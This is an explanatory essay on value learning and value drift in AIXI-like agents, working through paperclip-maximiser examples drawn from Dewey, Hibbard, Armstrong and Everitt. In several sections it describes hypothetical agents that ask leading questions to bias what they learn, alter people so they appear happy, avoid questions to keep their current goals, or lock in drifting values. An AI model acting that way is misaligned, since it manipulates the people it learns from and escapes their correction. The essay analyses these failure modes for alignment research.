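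The second post adds that wrapper-minds would be terrible to live with, because their goal stays in its original terms however much they learn. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind with the thirty-year-old's abilities would still use them to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It would also push the world to extremes, so even a small difference between its goal and people's goals could ruin their lives. nostalgebraist hopes that an AI that isn't a wrapper-mind might be open to persuasion, as people are.

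Several readers questioned the distinction. Donald Hobson pointed out that a changeable goal need not change the way a human's does. For example, an AI could maximise paperclips until it saw a walrus wearing a hat, and then maximise staples. Charlie Steiner replied that designers can program a goal to develop, and that the result is still equivalent to some fixed goal.

A third reader, Darcey, described a paperclip maximiser that has to find out from people what a paperclip is. It might learn that paperclips are for holding sheets of paper together, and conclude that both paper and people must continue to exist. If people began to clip thicker stacks, it might make bigger clips. Darcey asked whether this agent would count as a wrapper-mind.

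### Can anyone write the paperclip function?

Another argument from the same debate says that nobody could build an AIXI-like agent for most goals in the first place. It has five steps:

1. An agent that plans like AIXI needs a ready-made function that can score any outcome.
2. For a goal such as making paperclips, a function that scores observations fails when the agent looks away.
3. A function that scores the agent's internal picture of the world fails when its concepts change.
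4. The agent must therefore learn its utility function.
5. What an agent has learned can drift.

The first step is true of the formula, but it isn't always an obstacle. The rules of chess define a win, so a programmer can write the function in a few lines. The original AIXI's function is even simpler, since it only adds up rewards. Goals in the wider world are harder to specify, and rewards don't remove that difficulty, because a trainer who wants paperclips then has to recognise them every time in order to reward the agent correctly.

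For the second step, suppose the utility function counts the paperclips in the camera image. The designers would need to know what a region of space full of paperclips looks like through that camera, and a new sensor could make the count wrong. When the agent turns away, its paperclips no longer count toward the score. According to the argument, the agent would spend its time staring at paperclips instead of making more.

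The conclusion about staring is too strong. Suppose the agent can either watch 40 paperclips now, or work for four cycles in a room where it sees none and then watch 100. With ten cycles left, watching scores 10 × 40 = 400 and working scores 6 × 100 = 600, so the agent works. With only five cycles left, the scores are 200 and 100, so it watches. But it never has a reason to make paperclips that it won't see.

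The second step also assumes that the function scores only the latest observation. A function of the whole history could still count the 40 paperclips after the agent turned away. The designers would then have to write rules for what happens to paperclips out of sight, for instance when somebody borrows a few, and such rules amount to a model of the world. Hibbard makes the same point with his dogs. He can't see them, but he cares whether they are happy and judges from his mental model that they are.

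The third step concerns functions that score such a model. Suppose the function reads a stored number that stands for paperclips. If the agent later adopts a better theory of matter and describes the office in terms of atoms, that number may no longer exist, or it may stand for something else. To prevent this, the designers would have to know in advance how an agent much more intelligent than they are will represent the world.

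Hibbard had already proposed a way around this problem, in which the utility function contains a description and the agent looks for whatever fits it in the model it has learned. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, tests the idea in a tiny world with three on-off variables, of which the agent can observe two. The agent's utility is 1 whenever its action matches "the variable that is not observed". The two visible variables usually run through a repeating sequence of seven combinations, which two variables alone could not produce, so the agent infers a third. The agent can also feed itself false observations, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but this would lower its expected utility, because it would identify the hidden variable correctly only half the time, compared with 99% of the time when it watches the world.

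The description doesn't refer to a particular place in the model, so the agent can replace the model and match the description again. Hibbard grants that the description might match nothing, or several things at once. His example shows that a utility function can refer to something the agent hasn't discovered yet, but finding one variable among three is much easier than finding paperclips among atoms. The third step therefore describes a serious difficulty but doesn't prove that it can't be overcome.

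This step fits AIXI poorly, because AIXI's hypotheses include every environment program from the start, so it never acquires a new concept. Its designers would instead need a way to recognise paperclips inside arbitrary programs, which is the same problem as with the tidy room.

### From learned values to drifting values

Hibbard offers some support for the fourth step, since he thinks people cannot write their values down. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they preferred it. Hibbard also compares values to language, where translation programs based on linguists' rules worked less well than programs that learned from large samples of text.

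However, an agent can learn its utility function once and then stop. In Hibbard's two-stage design, the first agent only builds a model of the world, without acting in it. It learns from conversations that many simple assistants hold with one person each. A second agent then acts, using a utility function derived from the finished model. The designers can wait until the model seems accurate enough before starting the second agent. If they allow no further updates, the function cannot drift, but it also keeps any mistakes. Hibbard therefore wants the function to improve as the agent gathers more experience, which makes the fifth step relevant again.

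A learned function can change for the worse because of misleading examples or chance errors in training. The planner also tends to find outcomes that the function overrates, because it searches for high scores. If the function is accurate for all but one of a million plans and wildly overrates that one, a planner that takes the highest score will choose it. One reply to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* suggests that an agent choosing among 10,000 actions should rate each one by a level that the action's utility exceeds with 99.99% confidence. Actions with very uncertain utilities would then rarely be chosen.

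The best plan for any utility function is coherent, however strange the function is. This undermines a further claim in the argument for learned utility functions, that an agent with a faulty function would act incoherently because its plans would follow random errors. AIXI could maximise a function that depends only on its sensors, and would do so consistently for its whole lifetime. An agent with a badly specified function may well pursue a bizarre goal very competently.

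This objection assumes that the faulty function stays fixed. If engineers retrain the function every night, the agent may pursue one bizarre goal coherently on Monday and another on Tuesday. A badly specified utility function therefore doesn't cause drift by itself. Drift requires the function to keep changing, and even continued learning doesn't always cause drift.

### Two utility functions and one answer

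Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that learns its values while it acts. *value learning*, an overview on LessWrong, describes it as a utility maximiser comparable to AIXI. The designers supply a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each function U a probability P(U | h), based on the history h. The agent scores a complete history with the average

u\*(h) = Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over every U in the pool.

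Suppose the pool for Darcey's paperclip maximiser contains two functions. The first, "shape", counts all pieces of wire bent like a paperclip, and the second, "hold", counts only those that can hold paper. Each starts with a probability of one half. The agent can make either ten bent pieces that don't hold paper or six working clips. Before it starts, it can ask a person which kind counts. The learning rule then gives a probability of 0.9 to the function the person names.

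| History | Score by "shape" | Score by "hold" | Probability of "hold" | u\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question, ten bent pieces | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| No question, six working clips | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Answer "shape", ten bent pieces | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Answer "shape", six working clips | 6 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Answer "hold", ten bent pieces | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Answer "hold", six working clips | 6 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

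Without an answer, the agent prefers to make working clips. If the person says "shape", it makes bent pieces instead. Anyone who knows the pool and the learning rule can fill in the last column before the first cycle, so this switch is fixed in advance, though an observer might take it for a change in values. A second agent that had only this column, without the pool or the probabilities, would make the same choices. Dewey's agent is therefore equivalent to an agent with one fixed utility function of the history, and the argument that AIXI never rewrites its function also applies to u\*.

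This agent also has a reason to learn. If it assigns each answer a probability of one half, asking leads to a score of either 9 or 6, which averages 7.5. Not asking leads to 6, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to get an answer.

The equivalence suggests, in answer to Darcey's question, that an agent with a fixed utility function can still be open to persuasion. This agent is a wrapper-mind in nostalgebraist's sense, since u\* never changes, yet it asks people what they want and acts on what they tell it. People can persuade it only through what its learning rule counts as evidence, so if "shape" and "hold" are the only functions in the pool, no conversation will make it care about staples.

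Steiner's more general remark is less informative, because every policy maximises some fixed function, even the policy of Hobson's AI with the walrus. The equivalence for Dewey's agent is more informative because the agent actually uses u\* to compare plans, so we can also use u\* to predict what the agent will do to protect or improve its knowledge.

### When the agent can influence the evidence

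A fixed u\* doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn honestly. Suppose a leading question always produces the answer "shape". If the learning rule treats this answer like any other, the agent can expect a score of 9 from the leading question and only 7.5 from an honest one, so it will ask the leading question and make ten bent pieces. u\* gave that history a score of 9 from the beginning, so this isn't value drift.

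In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) stresses that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent already has some values while it is learning others. Its existing values may lead it to resist the new ones or manipulate the learning process. He reports that using probability distributions over utility functions can fully solve the problem, but warns that this may be too restrictive.

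In the example, a better learning rule would ignore answers to leading questions. After a leading question, the probabilities would stay at one half and the agent would make working clips for a score of 6, so the honest question, at 7.5, would again be the best choice. The rule can do this because the history contains the question as well as the answer. But whoever designs the rule has to anticipate the different ways an agent could bias an answer.

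One way is to change the people who give the answers. Hibbard admits that his 2001 proposal had this weakness. He suggested that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, but such an agent might alter people so that they always looked happy. His later design evaluates a possible future by the values that people hold when the agent starts to act, so the agent would not raise its score by later persuading everybody to admire useless pieces of wire. In another version of the design, the reference date moves forward so that the agent can keep up with real changes in human values.

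### Agents that plan by their current estimate

The equivalence holds only if the learning rule stays the same. Suppose engineers decide halfway through that people's answers are unreliable and reduce the probability of the named function from 0.9 to 0.6. The history in which the agent hears "shape" and makes ten bent pieces now scores 6 instead of 9. The agent ranks complete histories differently even though it has received no new evidence, which is value drift in the strict sense.

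The agent must also plan with the whole average, including what it might learn later. Many simpler designs would take the current estimate of the utility function and plan as if it were final. In the paperclip example, the current estimate weights "shape" and "hold" equally, so ten bent pieces score 5 and six working clips score 6, whatever anybody says later. Here is what three agents expect from asking an honest question:

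| Agent | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Plans by the whole average | 7.5 | 6 |
| Plans by its current estimate and foresees the update | 5.5 | 6 |
| Plans by its current estimate and does not foresee the update | 6 | 6 |

The second agent knows that if the answer is "shape", it will switch to bent pieces, which its current estimate scores at only 5. It therefore avoids the question, and would give up as much as 0.5 to do so. This is the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. Their Theorem 16 shows that it keeps choosing well by its current utility function, which in this case means refusing to learn.

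The third agent resembles their ignorant agent. It has no reason to ask or to avoid asking, but if it happens to hear an answer, its utility function changes and it pursues something its earlier plans didn't allow for. The equivalence fails because no single function guides its planning throughout, although the change may be what the designers wanted.

Hibbard describes the second agent's conflict in general terms. An agent's definition may include regular updates to an approximate utility function, but because the agent chooses its actions to maximise the present approximation, it might calculate that it should remove the updates. He calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. His remedy is to let the agent learn the value of its actions from records that already reflect the updates. He thinks this makes the agent less likely to tamper with its definition,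 but he has no proof that it never would.

*value learners and wireheading* draws a similar lesson from a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone must judge each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. The hedonistic agent judged actions in a similar way and gave itself a function that always returns 1, but a value learner's function depends on a rule about evidence. If that rule doesn't give a function weight just because the agent has installed it, installing "always 1" has no effect on u\*.

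These distinctions matter for measuring drift in a trained agent. An agent that switches from working clips to bent pieces may have drifted, or it may be following a fixed learning rule after the answer "shape". To find out which, an experimenter could tell the agent that the person had misspoken and meant "hold". An agent that still plans by u\* should return to working clips if its rule accepts corrections, while one whose function had changed for some other reason might keep producing bent pieces.

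Drifting values might also stabilize. One reply to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* compares an agent with unstable goals to a woman, Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. The human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. The two might also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, so that they no longer have to undo each other's work. The second agent in the table has the same kind of reason to make its current estimate permanent. Vladimir Nesov, replying to nostalgebraist, expects AI systems that are not wrapper-minds to become wrapper-minds or to build them.

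Another reply to the same post gives a reason to expect an agent's values to keep changing, which is that its existing values may give it little guidance in an unfamiliar field. For example, someone with ordinary moral views who has to choose between charities might consider adopting utilitarianism, notice that it conflicts with some of those views, and accept only a restricted version. In this account, the agent's old values give it a reason to add a new one, provided that the new one interferes with them as little as possible. An agent can do this only if it can recognise that its values are incomplete, which an agent that treats its current estimate as final cannot do.
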